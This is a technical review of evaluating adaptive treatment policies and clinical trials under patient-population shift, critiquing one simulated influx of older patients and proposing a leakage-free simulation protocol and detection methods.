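Robertson and colleagues argue that critics have generalised from Thompson sampling to a whole family of rules, including some that drift barely affects. They add that time trends can distort any adaptive trial, including those that drop treatments early or add new ones. They also note that few studies have tried to estimate how large these trends are in practice. The BATTLE lung-cancer trial, which recruited for three years, enrolled more smokers towards the end, but a few such examples aren't enough for a designer to know what to expect.

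The strongest results for adaptation come from trials with several treatments. In the simulations of *Effects of Allocation Method and Time Trends*, 240 patients entered in stages, and a third of the patients in each stage after the first always received the control. In one scenario, the control's success rate jumped by 15 points after 144 patients. Analyses that ignored the jump had false-positive rates of 4–5% instead of 2.5%. When the model included a separate term for each stage, the adaptive designs far outperformed fixed allocation. This result doesn't extend to trials of two treatments, where equal allocation is hard to beat.

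In those simulations, drift shifted every treatment by the same amount on the log-odds scale, as the model assumes. If older patients respond differently to one of the drugs, the stage terms can't account for the change.

Platform trials, which run for years while treatments join and leave, need to model changes over time. A new treatment's control group may include patients who enrolled before it was available, and even a comparison limited to patients enrolled at the same time can be biased if the allocation ratio changed. *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients*, which covers the design of one such trial, reports a very large rise in the false-positive rate when the model ignored drift, and a rate below 7% when it included drift.

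Some of these models assume that change is gradual. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) tests the "Time Machine", a Bayesian model that smooths outcomes over time. When its settings strongly favoured smooth trends, strong upward trends inflated false positives. Settings that allowed larger jumps kept errors under control, but the model then made less use of earlier control patients. *Robust and Data-Adaptive Integration of Nonconcurrent Data in Platform Trials* (2026) likewise builds on the idea that patients who enrol close together in time resemble one another, which may not hold during a sudden influx of older patients.

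### Whose treatment effect

Even with a perfect correction for time, researchers must still decide which effect the trial should estimate. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends*, distinguish the average effect over everyone who could have received a treatment from the effect in the latest period alone. Suppose that, in the two-drug trial, B cuts the failure rate of the younger patients by 6 points and raises that of the older ones by 4. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, B lowers the failure rate by 1 point. With the weights from the blocked analysis, the reduction is 2.1 points, but in the latest period B raises the failure rate by 4 points.

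A regulator might reasonably ask for the average over the whole trial, but a ward full of older people needs the figure for the latest period, which comes only from the second half. With 100 older patients on A and 400 on B, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the drugs is about 11 percentage points, too wide to show which drug the ward should use. An equal split of those 500 patients would have reduced the margin to about 9 points, but 150 more of them would have received A, the drug that had looked worse when the older patients began to arrive.

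## A simulated influx of older patients: one experiment examined

Unlike a trial that recruits during an influx, a simulation can be rerun with patients made older at a chosen moment and everything else kept the same. Qin and colleagues came close to this in 2025, when they tested their clinical decision system on a simulated stream of patients that suddenly became older. A 2026 follow-up paper repeats the results and concludes that the system adapted effectively and maintained treatment quality. Neither paper reports how well the older patients did, so the conclusion rests on indirect measures.

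### Ten numbers and five treatments

Each simulated patient is described by ten numbers between 0 and 1, for blood pressure, heart rate, glucose, creatinine (a marker of kidney function), haemoglobin, temperature, blood oxygen, age, sex and body mass index. Starting glucose, for example, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At each step the patient gets one of five treatments: drug A, B or C, a combination, or a placebo. The simulator then changes the readings according to the treatment and several interaction effects, and adds a little noise. The reward penalises readings far from 0.5, adds a bonus when key readings move towards it, and subtracts a cost for the treatment.

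The 10,000 simulated histories ran to at most 50 steps each. A cautious rule chose the treatments, giving the glucose-lowering drug more often when glucose was high, for instance. From these records the system learned in three stages:

1. Five neural networks learned to predict a patient's next readings. Together they form a digital twin, a learned model that simulates how a patient responds to treatment.
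2. An outcome model learned to predict the immediate result of each treatment. The reward for learning is a treatment's predicted advantage over a conservative reference.
3. A method called batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) learned a policy, choosing only among treatments common enough in the records.

Inside the twin, the policy's average return (its total discounted reward) was 37.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 35.3 to 39.5. It was compared with four rival methods. Neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ), which refits a network to all the data in each round, scored 37.5. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) and Double DQN, a variant that curbs over-optimistic estimates, both scored 36.7. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for treatments that are rare in the data, scored 16.3. The policy was therefore a reasonable starting point, but its confidence interval contains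 the averages of the first three rivals, so these figures don't show that it was better than them. The figures also depend on the twin being right. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such simulators, warns that an inaccurate learned simulator can amplify bias.

### When the system asks an expert

In use, the system recommends the treatment with the highest average Q-value across its five Q-networks. To decide whether to consult an expert, it divides the standard deviation of each treatment's five Q-values by the absolute value of their average. It maps the largest of these ratios to the range from 0 to 1 and consults the expert if the result exceeds 0.2, which happens when the standard deviation for any treatment is more than about 20% of the average.

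Suppose the networks estimate a drug's value at 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11. The ratio is 0.08, so the drug triggers no query. If they estimate it at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the spread is the same, but the ratio is 0.79 and the drug triggers a query. A query can therefore mean that the networks disagree or only that the expected value is close to zero. It can also come from a treatment the system would not have recommended.

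Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used the same ratio across ten networks to steer a simulated truck. They set the threshold from the ratio's values in familiar traffic, then tested the truck in situations far from its training. The ratio rose and the truck chose safe actions, whereas a standard deep Q-network caused collisions. They gave each network a fixed random component and a different sample of the data, which helps the networks disagree where data are scarce. Qin and colleagues trained their five networks online from one shared buffer and don't report whether disagreement rose when the older patients arrived.

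The experiment on older patients doesn't compare the rule with random queries either. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) made that comparison in a different learning problem. Choosing queries by uncertainty reduced errors faster than choosing them at random when the new task was far from the training tasks, but made little difference when it was close. The rule could therefore be useful in a large influx, but this experiment can't confirm that.

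### The influx and the results

The online test began by replaying 1,000 transitions from the earlier records, each a single step in one patient's treatment. A live generator then supplied new patients, and the simulation added 0.3 to each one's scaled age, equivalent to 21.6 years on the 18-to-90 scale. The simulation clipped scaled ages at 1, so everyone who would have been over 68 was assigned an age of 90.

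Qin and colleagues don't give the original distribution of ages. If it resembled that of glucose, about 16% of the new patients would be 90, compared with 0.6% of the original ones. The importance weight at that age would be about 26, which is high but finite, and the original population would have included people of nearly every age. The test would then be easier than the problem facing a ward whose records include no one older than 61.

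Whenever the expert had labelled 20 more cases, the learner ran an update of 20 small adjustments, each based on 32 cases from its buffer. These are the results for the whole run:

| Method | Steps with a query | Updates | Labels in the final buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 13.05% | 80 | 1,620 |
| DQN | 15.48% | 45 | 920 |
| Double DQN | 13.70% | 69 | 1,400 |
| NFQ | 14.49% | 70 | 1,420 |
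| CQL | 20.84% | 39 | 800 |

The proposed method requested help 16% less often than DQN and 5% less often than Double DQN. It also responded fastest, in 1.2 milliseconds on average. The online results include no measure of spread between runs, so the 5% difference could be due to chance.

The query rates may not be comparable, because the rule needs several networks and the standard DQN has only one. Qin and colleagues don't explain how they measured uncertainty for the other methods. For a BCQ policy without an ensemble, they substitute a measure based on the variance of the patient's state and keep the threshold at 0.2. Their results table labels their own method "BCQ", although the text describes it as an ensemble. If the methods used different measures, the same threshold would give them different query rates even if they were equally uncertain.

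### Whether the system adapted

Adaptation would mean that treatment of the older patients improved as the system learned about them. None of the reported online measures tracks patient outcomes, and return appears only in the offline comparison, which didn't include the influx.

A query rate that jumped after the influx and then declined might still have hinted at adaptation, but Qin and colleagues report only the average for the whole run. If the proposed method ran for about 12,400 steps, as its label count suggests, an average of 13% could mean that the rate rose from 5% before the influx to 14% after it or fell from 50% to 10%.

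The experiment also has no comparison run in which the patients stayed the same age, which matters because the source of patients changed at the same moment as their ages. The first 1,000 transitions came from stored histories, in which many patients were partway through treatment and the cautious rule had already chosen the drugs. The live generator then supplied new patients, whose blood pressure and glucose could have differed from those in the stored records even without a change in age. The system might have reacted to that difference. If the stream replayed whole histories of 50 steps, the 1,000 transitions would represent only 20 patients. The learners may also have trained on some of the replayed records, and this leakage could make the period before the influx look easier than it was.

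The follow-up paper describes the new patients as higher-risk, with shifted vital signs, while the 2025 paper mentions only a shift in age. Yet both papers report the same numbers of labels and updates. Separate runs with different shifts would be very unlikely to produce identical counts, so at least one description of the patients is probably incomplete. Replacing stored patients with new ones could account for the shifted vital signs, but neither paper gives this explanation.

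It is also unclear whether the influx changed which treatments the system should choose. Qin and colleagues don't say that age affects any treatment's result in the generator. Their examples of how a patient's condition matters involve glucose and oxygen. In their feature-importance analysis, glucose, blood pressure, heart rate, haemoglobin and creatinine account for 71% of the total, and the other five features, including age, share the remaining 29%. If the penalty for readings far from 0.5 covers age, older patients earn lower rewards on every treatment, but their best treatment stays the same. In that case, the original policy was as good for the new patients as for the old ones, and the system had nothing to adapt to.

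The safety results don't help settle the question. A rule-based gate checks each recommendation against a list of contraindications and allowed ranges for blood pressure, heart rate, glucose, oxygen and temperature. The safety score is the share of steps that pass every check without a fallback or an expert's override. All five methods scored 1.0 online and 0.999 offline, even CQL, whose return was less than half that of the others. Age isn't among the listed ranges, so making patients older would not by itself lower the score.

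A perfect score is also hard to reconcile with the generator's stated starting distributions. If blood pressure, heart rate and glucose vary independently, about half of new patients would start outside at least one allowed range. The gate may work differently from its description, or the live patients' readings may not have followed those distributions.

### Counting the labels

In every row of the results, the number of labels equals 20 × (updates + 1). This fits the update rule if the first 20 labels didn't trigger an update, perhaps because the learner needed at least 32 cases to fill a batch.

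The query rates are harder to explain. If each query produces one label, dividing each method's labels by its query rate gives a run of about 12,400 steps for the proposed method, 10,200 for Double DQN, 9,800 for NFQ, 5,900 for DQN and 3,800 for CQL. But Qin and colleagues say that all methods saw exactly the same sequence of transitions. In runs of equal length, CQL should have collected the most labels because it queried most often, yet it collected the fewest.

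There may be an innocent explanation. The methods could have worked through the same sequence but stopped at different points. A query may also not always produce a label, since the system is designed to gather uncertain cases and then pick a varied batch for the expert. But the system would have to discard many cases, because over 12,400 steps CQL would have made nearly 2,600 queries and kept 800 labels. The query rate could also be an average over only part of the run. Giving every method the same running time would not explain the gap, because each handled about ten cases a second, so 12,400 steps would take 21 minutes and 3,800 steps about six.

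If the runs did differ in length, older patients made up 92% of the proposed method's stream and 74% of CQL's, so the query rates would have been measured on different mixtures of patients.

Qin and colleagues say the low query rate saves experts' time and treat the large buffer as a sign of data efficiency. But a buffer of 1,620 labels also means that the expert did twice as much work as for CQL. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, cautions that more labels or queries don't automatically resolve uncertainty. The number of updates is a weak measure for the same reason, because every 20 new labels trigger an update whether or not it improves the policy.

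The run was also too short to test how a large store of old cases affects the learner. At a query rate of 13%, the first 1,000 steps would have produced about 130 labels, or 8% of the final total. After months of use on a ward, the 10,000-case buffer would fill up with younger patients, but in this run it never came close.

### The simulated expert

The 2025 paper mentions an expert simulator but doesn't describe it. According to the follow-up, a pre-trained outcome model stood in for the clinician. That model learned from the original patients' records, so its labels for older patients could add no information beyond those records.

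Suppose the outcome model overestimates how well drug A works at 85. Each query about an 85-year-old returns the same wrong answer, and after enough updates the system's five networks are likely to agree on drug A. The query rate would then fall, which could look like successful adaptation. The labels also arrive immediately, which they wouldn't do in a hospital.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) gives another reason to doubt that a low query rate means the system is safe. In tests on images, the stated confidence of network ensembles predicted their accuracy less well when the test images came from a different source. A threshold that works for the original patients may therefore be too lenient for older ones.

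### Stated limits and missing code

The claims in the 2025 paper are more modest than those in the follow-up. In their conclusion, Qin and colleagues emphasise speed, a safety score near 1 and a modular design, and they limit the results to a simulated evaluation. They name three limitations: reliance on the simulator's accuracy, retrospective evaluation and fixed clinical thresholds. They plan to study thresholds that adjust after a shift. Their design calls for full retraining after a major shift that leaves the policy without relevant data, but the online test used only small updates.

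The response time shows that consulting five networks takes very little computing time. The twin, the outcome model and the policy are separate components, so another group could replace the simulated expert without redesigning the rest. The age shift is described exactly, so the experiment is easier to repeat than many others.

The follow-up adds real records of ovarian cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public database, but includes no influx of older patients. Query rates on these records ranged from 40% to 57%, depending on the method. In five example cases, with patients aged 42 to 67, the system recommended the treatment that doctors had given. This agreement is weak evidence that the recommendations were good, because the method allows only treatments that were common enough in the records. The follow-up states that it has no external or prospective validation and leaves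 the detection of unfamiliar patients for future work.

The simulation's code would answer many of the questions about it. The generator would show whether age affects any treatment, and a log of the stream would show how many older patients each method received. In a reproducibility checklist, Qin and colleagues promise to release all the code on publication. As of December 2026 there appears to be no public repository. Their laboratory's page lists the work as a preprint and links to no code, and DHAI Lab's *Digital Twin Powered Decision Making AI* lists a "Digital Twin Platform" among the project's products without giving its source code.

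## Simulating a shift without leaking it into the evaluation

Leakage occurs when information that would not exist in real use reaches the learner, the people who tune it or the calculation that scores it. For example, a learner can do well because the simulation supplied the date on which older patients would start to arrive, which no ward could know in advance. Public code would let readers check a simulated influx, but it would not make the test fair. Most leaks are accidental, and they rarely show in the results.

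### How a shift leaks

The most obvious leak is the timing of the shift. Suppose a learner discards its old data every 1,000 patients, and the incoming patients become older starting with patient 1,001. The learner then resets exactly when the population changes. If the shift came at a random point, the next reset would come 500 patients later on average. This can happen by accident, because people who write simulations tend to pick round numbers.

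Scaling can also leak the shift. Many learners rescale each covariate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On the ward in the earlier example, ages run from 25 to 61 before the influx and from 47 to 83 after it. If the mean and standard deviation come only from the earlier patients, an 83-year-old has a scaled age of 3.8, while no earlier patient is above 1.7. If they come from the whole stream, half of which arrived after the influx, the 83-year-old's scaled age is only 1.9. The unfamiliar patient then looks fairly ordinary because the scale includes the ages of people who had not yet arrived.

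A third source of leakage is tuning on the stream that provides the final score. A team might try twenty window lengths on one stream, keep the best and report its regret on that same stream. If all twenty are equally good and chance varies each result independently with a standard deviation of about ten recoveries, the winner will look, on average, about 19 recoveries better than it is.

The same patient can also appear in both the training and test data. Intensive-care histories contain many steps per patient, so assigning steps at random puts almost every patient in both sets. Qin and colleagues avoided this in their offline data by assigning each patient's whole history to one set. Repetition is harder to avoid when the experimenter makes a population older by resampling old patients. If the records include 200 patients over 80 and the influx needs 5,000, at least 96% of the draws repeat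 an earlier patient, and the learner may have already trained on that patient's outcome.

A test patient can influence a policy without being in its training data. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 770 intensive-care patients and compared a policy trained for everybody with policies trained for groups of similar patients. The group policies did better for about two thirds of the 70 held-out patients, or slightly more. But the researchers sorted all the patients into groups before holding any out. A held-out patient's group therefore depended on the record of the whole stay, which a ward does not have at admission, so some of the advantage may come from the sorting.

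Covariates may include data recorded after the treatment decision. If a learner choosing a drug at hour six receives the day's average blood pressure, that average includes 18 hours of later readings, which the drug has affected. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) lists this among the recurring failures of reinforcement learning in healthcare and adds that it biases the evaluation toward the policy that produced the records.

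Finally, the simulated patients may carry a mark that real ones would not. In Qin and colleagues' influx, clipping created a spike at exactly 90, which by the earlier estimate held about 16% of the new patients and 0.6% of the old ones. In a stream with equal numbers of each, 96% of patients recorded as 90 would be new, so a learner could use that age to identify the new population. De-identified American records often do group together everyone over 89, but no real influx has a spike made up of people whose actual age was 69.

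Other marks are easier to miss. Adding 21.6 years produces fractional ages, whereas hospitals record whole years, and generated patients may have no missing blood tests. An easy check is to build the "before" and "after" parts of a stream with the same software as the real test, but leave the ages alone, then train a classifier to tell the two parts apart. If it does better than guessing, something other than age distinguishes them.

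### When the same model trains and scores

Many teams fit a model to hospital records, train a policy inside it and use the same model to estimate how well the policy works. Training favors the treatments the model rates highly, including those it overrates. If the model overestimates how well drug A works for 85-year-olds, the policy learns to give them drug A, and the evaluation repeats the overestimate.

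In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) used a simulation to test what happens when the same model chooses a policy and evaluates it. In the simulation, an agency assigned refugees to 43 American locations. Each person's chance of finding work depended half on the person and half on the location, and nobody was better suited to one location than to another, so no assignment could raise total employment once every place was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used each model to assign 1,000 more and predict how many would find work. A method copied from published research predicted gains of around 60%. Published estimates for refugee matching run from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't prove those wrong, but it shows that the method would report such gains even if there were none. Of 55 papers in *Management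 Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies over the past decade, 53 had evaluated them with a model of this kind.

The usual remedy is to train the scoring model on different people from those used to train the learner. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can fail, because two models of the same type can make the same errors. Most flexible models pull their estimates for rare cases toward the average. If each half of the data contains only a handful of people over 80, both models will estimate that drug A helps them about as much as it helps everyone else. After an influx of older patients, that shared error would affect most of the patients.

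Their unbiased alternative, inverse probability weighting, uses only people whose recorded treatment matches the policy's choice, and it was too noisy to be useful with 43 options. Sepsis researchers also have trouble evaluating policies from recorded data. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), two methods were used to estimate the value of a policy that chose treatments at random, using the same 500 held-out patients. The estimate was positive with a method that relied on a fitted model, and negative with one that also corrected the model with recorded outcomes.

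In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a digital twin on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients and used it to plan sepsis treatment by simulating each option and picking the best. To try to keep the planner from exploiting the model that scored it, they planned with a version saved 40% of the way through training and scored the plans with a later one. The plans still scored better than the doctors' choices, and they conclude that this rules out such exploitation.

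That is too strong, because both versions learned from the same records. When the simulated steroid doses in a 24-hour period rose from one to twenty, the twin's predicted mortality fell from 38% to 12%. Presumably few real patients received twenty doses in a day, so the prediction is probably an extrapolation that another version of the same network might well share. When its goal was to reduce deaths, the planner recommended more steroids than the doctors gave. Trials suggest that steroids help in sepsis, but the twin's predictions can't be used as evidence of how much they help.

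Testing on a simulator from a different model family is a more independent check. *MIND* (2026) describes a system that interviews simulated psychiatric patients and diagnoses them. Its accuracy was 69.0% when the language model Qwen3-8B simulated the patients, and 67.4% and 66.1% when models from two other families did. It was more accurate than the two systems it was compared with in all three cases. For drug treatment, the equivalent would be to train a policy on patients simulated by a neural network and evaluate it on patients simulated by physiological equations.

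Another option is to change the simulator after training. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, note that earlier learned policies for prostate cancer had been tested only in the models used to train them. In their simulator, which is fitted to 32 patients, drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells compete for space. A learned policy for pausing and resuming the drug abiraterone raised the average time to disease progression from 29.6 months, under a clinical trial's simple rule, to 50.4 months. Random errors of up to about 20% in the blood marker removed a substantial part of that gain, and training with such errors recovered most of it. Xie and colleagues also altered how fast the tumour grows and how strongly the cells compete. These are useful tests, although every altered tumour still follows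 the same equations.

### Ways of making patients older

Qin and colleagues added a constant to each patient's age. This is easy to describe and repeat, but it leaves the patient's other characteristics unchanged. A 50-year-old who becomes 72 keeps the same kidney filtration rate, when it should be about 22 units lower. The problem is worse with stored records. If the original patient recovered on drug A and the programmer keeps that outcome, the new record shows a 72-year-old who responds like a 50-year-old. A stream of such records contains a concept shift. To simulate only a covariate shift, the generator has to calculate each outcome after changing the age.

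Resampling draws whole patients from the records, older ones more often. Each patient is real, so the relationships between age, kidney function and illness stay realistic. But a few patients make up most of the sample. If ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years, raising the mean by 21.6 years reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 records to about 390. Resampling also can't produce anyone older than the oldest patient on file.

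Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, avoid some of that noise. They describe a shift by a few numbers, such as how many standard deviations δ the mean age moves, and estimate a model's average loss after the shift without reweighting any records:

new loss ≈ old loss + δ · cov(loss, z) + ½δ² · cov(loss, z²)

Here z is age in standard deviations from the old mean, and cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With an error rate of 11%, covariances of 0.03 and 0.02, and a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, the estimate is 11% + 5.4% + 3.2%, or about 20%. The formula is an approximation for small shifts, so it is less reliable at 1.8 standard deviations. For example, it would miss the harm from a drug that becomes toxic only above age 80.

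Their method can also search for the most harmful shift. They tested it on a classifier that guessed gender from synthetic images of faces, with 31 adjustable probabilities for features such as baldness and lipstick. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% to an average of 87.4% under the worst shifts that the formula found. A search based on reweighted records found milder shifts. It estimated that accuracy under them would be 82.1%, but the actual figure was 88.9%. This search had probably settled on shifts for which its own estimate was unreliable, much as a policy comes to exploit errors in the model used to train it. Neither search can create new ages, because shifts of this kind only change how common the existing cases are.

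Conditional generative models are meant to fill in the thin parts of the data. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generative network on real test records, choose a new distribution for one or more covariates, such as age, and have the network generate the rest of each record to match. They checked the idea with seven kinds of model that predicted death from prostate cancer data. The models learned from American patients, and the task was to estimate their accuracy on British ones from a few facts about the British patients. These are the average errors in the estimates:

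| Test data | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated patients | 2.3 points |
| American patients, resampled to match | 18.0 points |
| American patients, unchanged | 25.8 points |

The result is impressive, but the conditions suited the method. American ages ran from 37 to 95 and British ages from 44 to 95, so the network never had to generate an age missing from its data. The estimates were poor when the network received only one British covariate, because the two groups also differed in others. Simulating an influx of nursing home patients would probably have the same problem if the experimenter specified only their ages.

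The choice of network also matters. In another test, van Breugel and colleagues estimated accuracy for different racial groups. The error for the largest group was 0.3 points with their preferred network, 16 with a second type and 26 with a third. For groups with fewer than ten records, the uncertainty intervals were 10 to 20 points wide. All of these networks predicted outcomes and did not choose treatments. A generator trained on hospital records also learns which drugs doctors gave to whom, so its simulated 85-year-olds on drug A may do well only because doctors gave that drug to the healthier patients of that age.

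The cleanest approach is to write a generator that draws a patient's age, then kidney function given age, then illness, then the outcome of each drug given all of these. Changing the age distribution also changes the variables that depend on age, but the response to each drug at a given age and kidney function stays the same by construction. The weakness is that the equations are invented. If they include frailty but the learner's records do not, an influx of frailer patients will look like a concept shift in those records. That can be a useful test if the experimenter intended it.

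### Simulators that already exist

Few public simulators were built with an influx of older patients in mind:

| Simulator | Treatment decision | Can the experimenter change age? | Does age affect the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthea | Usual care for many diseases | Yes, directly | Only where a disease module includes it |
| ICU-Sepsis | Fluids and blood-pressure drugs | Indirectly, through the starting states | Only through group averages |
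| EpiCare | 16 treatments for an invented disease | No | No |
| DTR-Bench | Cancer, diabetes and sepsis treatment | No common setting | Patients vary, but not by age as such |
| simglucose | Insulin for type 1 diabetes | By choosing children, adolescents or adults | Through each patient's parameters |
| MedGym | Treatment of sepsis or low blood pressure | By choosing whose simulators to use | Through each patient's own model |

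Synthea, an open-source program from the research organisation MITRE, generates synthetic medical histories from birth onward. It is a good source of plausible older patients, with their diagnoses and prescriptions. But it mostly simulates usual care, so it provides little information about how the same patient would have done on another drug. An experimenter could therefore take patients from Synthea and generate their outcomes with a separate set of equations.

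*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) condenses the records of about 17,000 patients into 716 states and 25 combinations of drug doses, with a table of the chance of moving from each state to every other. A separate table holds the share of patients who start in each state, so a simulation can make incoming patients older by raising the shares for states with a high average age. The best policy is known exactly, which makes regret easier to calculate. Under that policy, 88% of simulated patients survive, compared with 78% under random treatment.

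The best treatment in each ICU-Sepsis state stays the same whatever the starting mix of patients, so an influx of older patients can test whether a learner knows enough about the states that have become common. The states group patients by 47 features at once, so a simulated patient can move from a state with an average age of 80 to one with an average age of 60, which makes an age shift hard to simulate. If doctors rarely gave a treatment in some state, the simulator replaces its effect with the average effect of the treatments they commonly gave there, which hides any particular harm or benefit to older patients. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to draw medical conclusions.

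EpiCare's simulated patients have disease states and symptoms but no age. According to *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), each random seed creates a different disease, with its own symptoms and treatment effects, which makes it hard to tune a learner to one version. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rewards as 64 points for remission, minus 64 for an adverse event and a small penalty for each treatment. Experimenters could use EpiCare to test how a learner copes with a new mix of symptoms, but they would have to invent any link to age.

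The simglucose program simulates ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults with diabetes, but no elderly people. Each virtual person has a set of physiological parameters, and the recorded age is only a label, so changing it would not change how insulin works.

MedGym comes closest to real variation between patients because each simulator learns from one person's record. However, if an 80-year-old received only low doses, the record contains little information about high ones, so the simulator relies on general equations and a network's extrapolation to predict their effects. MedGym also lets the time between decisions vary, whereas DTR-Bench, EpiCare and ICU-Sepsis advance in fixed steps.

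### A protocol

No existing simulator does the whole job, but an experimenter can get a fair test by taking these steps in order:

1. Write the outcome model first and keep it separate from the learner. It should have a different form from the learner's model, and the learner should receive outcomes only for the treatments it gives.
2. Write several versions of it. On the imaginary ward, the benefit of drug B could continue in a straight line after 61 in one version and bend in another. In a third, the two drugs should be equally good for everyone, so that any reported gain exposes a fault in the evaluation.
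3. Draw the time of the change at random for each run, and keep it from the learner and the people tuning it. Some runs should have no change at all.
4. Tune each learner on separate streams, with shifts of different sizes and in both directions, then freeze the settings. If every tuning stream becomes older, the designers will build that expectation into the learner.
5. Run each learner on pairs of streams that use the same random seeds, one with the influx and one without.
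6. Add a third stream with a placebo shift, in which a covariate that affects nothing changes as sharply as age did.
7. Score every patient before the learner trains on that patient's outcome.
8. Report regret by age group and by time since the change.

In each pair of streams, patient number 1,400 should differ only in age and whatever follows from it, and the same random draws should determine the patient's outcome. This requires separate random-number generators for the patients, their outcomes and the learner's exploration. If everything draws from one generator, a single extra random choice by the learner in one stream shifts all later draws in that stream, and the pairing is lost. If regret has a correlation of 0.9 between the two streams, an experimenter needs only a tenth as many runs as with independent streams to measure the effect of the influx with the same precision.

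A placebo shift, in a covariate that doesn't affect treatment response such as wristband number, separates learning about age from reacting to anything new. A linear learner's uncertainty margin is about 3.9 times as wide for a patient 3.8 standard deviations from the average as for an average patient, whether the unusual covariate is age or wristband number. If wristband numbers jump and the learner starts experimenting on everyone, the extra regret comes from its caution and should be reported.

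In test-then-train (or prequential) evaluation, the learner receives a patient's covariates and chooses a treatment, and the experimenter records the score before adding the outcome to the training data. If outcomes take 30 days, the experimenter adds each one 30 simulated days after treatment. The learner may use the covariates immediately because a ward also has them at admission.

Since the programmer knows the true chance of recovery μ(x, a) for each patient x and treatment a, the score need not depend on whether a particular patient happened to recover. For each patient, the regret is

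μ(x, best treatment) − μ(x, chosen treatment)

When treatment takes many steps, the experimenter has to compare the value of the chosen action with the value of the best action. The tables in ICU-Sepsis make this possible.

A single average over the run can hide a large loss after the influx. Suppose a learner loses 4 recoveries per 1,000 patients before the influx and 64 per 1,000 after it. Over 10,000 earlier patients and 500 new ones, the average loss is only about 7 per 1,000. Separate figures for the first hundred new patients, the next few hundred and so on show whether the loss is shrinking. Separate figures by age show whether the learner got better at treating people in their eighties but worse at treating people in their forties. To test whether the learner can still treat younger patients well, the stream should run long enough for them to start arriving again, also at an undisclosed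 time.

### Hidden from the learner, open to readers

The team can hide the change times while it tunes and runs the learners, then publish the generator, the seeds, the change times and every setting it tried. Outsiders cannot check whether the test was sound unless they know when the change came and how the outcomes arose, and the gaps in the published account of Qin and colleagues' experiment show how much that matters. To prove that it did not adjust the change times afterwards, the team can publish beforehand a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file.

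Publishing the test makes it unreliable for evaluating later learners, because the next team can build a learner that expects the bend at 61, perhaps without noticing. New seeds alone would not fix this, because the equations would be the same. Later tests also need newly drawn equations, or an independent group that keeps a private set and runs other people's learners on it.

Hiding the date of a shift from the learner is not always realistic. A neighbouring emergency department usually announces its closure, and influenza comes every winter. A hospital could give its learner this information, so providing an announced date in the simulation is not leakage. It is a different experiment, though, so a fair evaluation would test the learner with and without the date and report the two results separately.

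## Detecting that the patient population has changed

When nobody announces a change in the patient population, the hospital has to detect it in its own data. It is easy to confuse a change in patients' ages with a loss of accuracy in the model behind the treatment policy, or either of these with harm to patients from the wrong choice of drug. Patients' ages can change a lot while the policy still chooses the right drug for everyone. The model can also overestimate the benefit of every drug by the same amount, so its predictions are wrong even though it still recommends the right drugs.

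### How many patients each answer takes

Suppose a hospital knows its old average exactly and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ, it needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

new patients, where σ is the standard deviation between patients. On the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found a mean age of 67.8 and a standard deviation of 19.6. A jump of 21.6 years, the size in Qin and colleagues' simulation, would show in about 7 patients. No real ward in Toronto would see such a jump, because its average patient would then be 89. A rise of three years is more plausible and takes about 335 patients.

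Outcomes vary more than ages do, relative to the changes that matter, and they arrive later. If 30% of patients used to respond to a drug and 24% do now, detecting the drop takes about 440 patients with known outcomes, using the version of the formula for percentages. Finding out whether another drug has become better takes even more patients, because the hospital has to compare two groups. If drug B is now ahead by 8 percentage points and recovery rates are near 50%, the hospital needs about 610 patients on each drug.

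The last column assumes forty admissions a day, all of them relevant to the question, and outcomes measured at 30 days:

| Question | Example | Patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the age mix moved? | Mean age up 21.6 years | 7 | A few hours |
| Has the age mix moved? | Mean age up 3 years | 335 | 8 days |
| Is the model less accurate? | Response down from 30% to 24% | 440 | 41 days |
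| Is the policy choosing the wrong drug? | The other drug better by 8 points | 610 on each drug | 61 days |

### Comparing old patients with new ones

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two groups on one covariate. For age, it calculates the share of each group that is younger than a given age, and measures the largest gap between the two shares across all ages. On the imaginary ward, ages used to run from 25 to 61 and now run from 47 to 83. There, 61% of the earlier patients were under 47 and none of the new ones are, so the gap is 0.61. With many earlier records and m new patients, a gap above about 1.36/√m is significant at the 5% level. This threshold is about 0.14 for 100 new patients.

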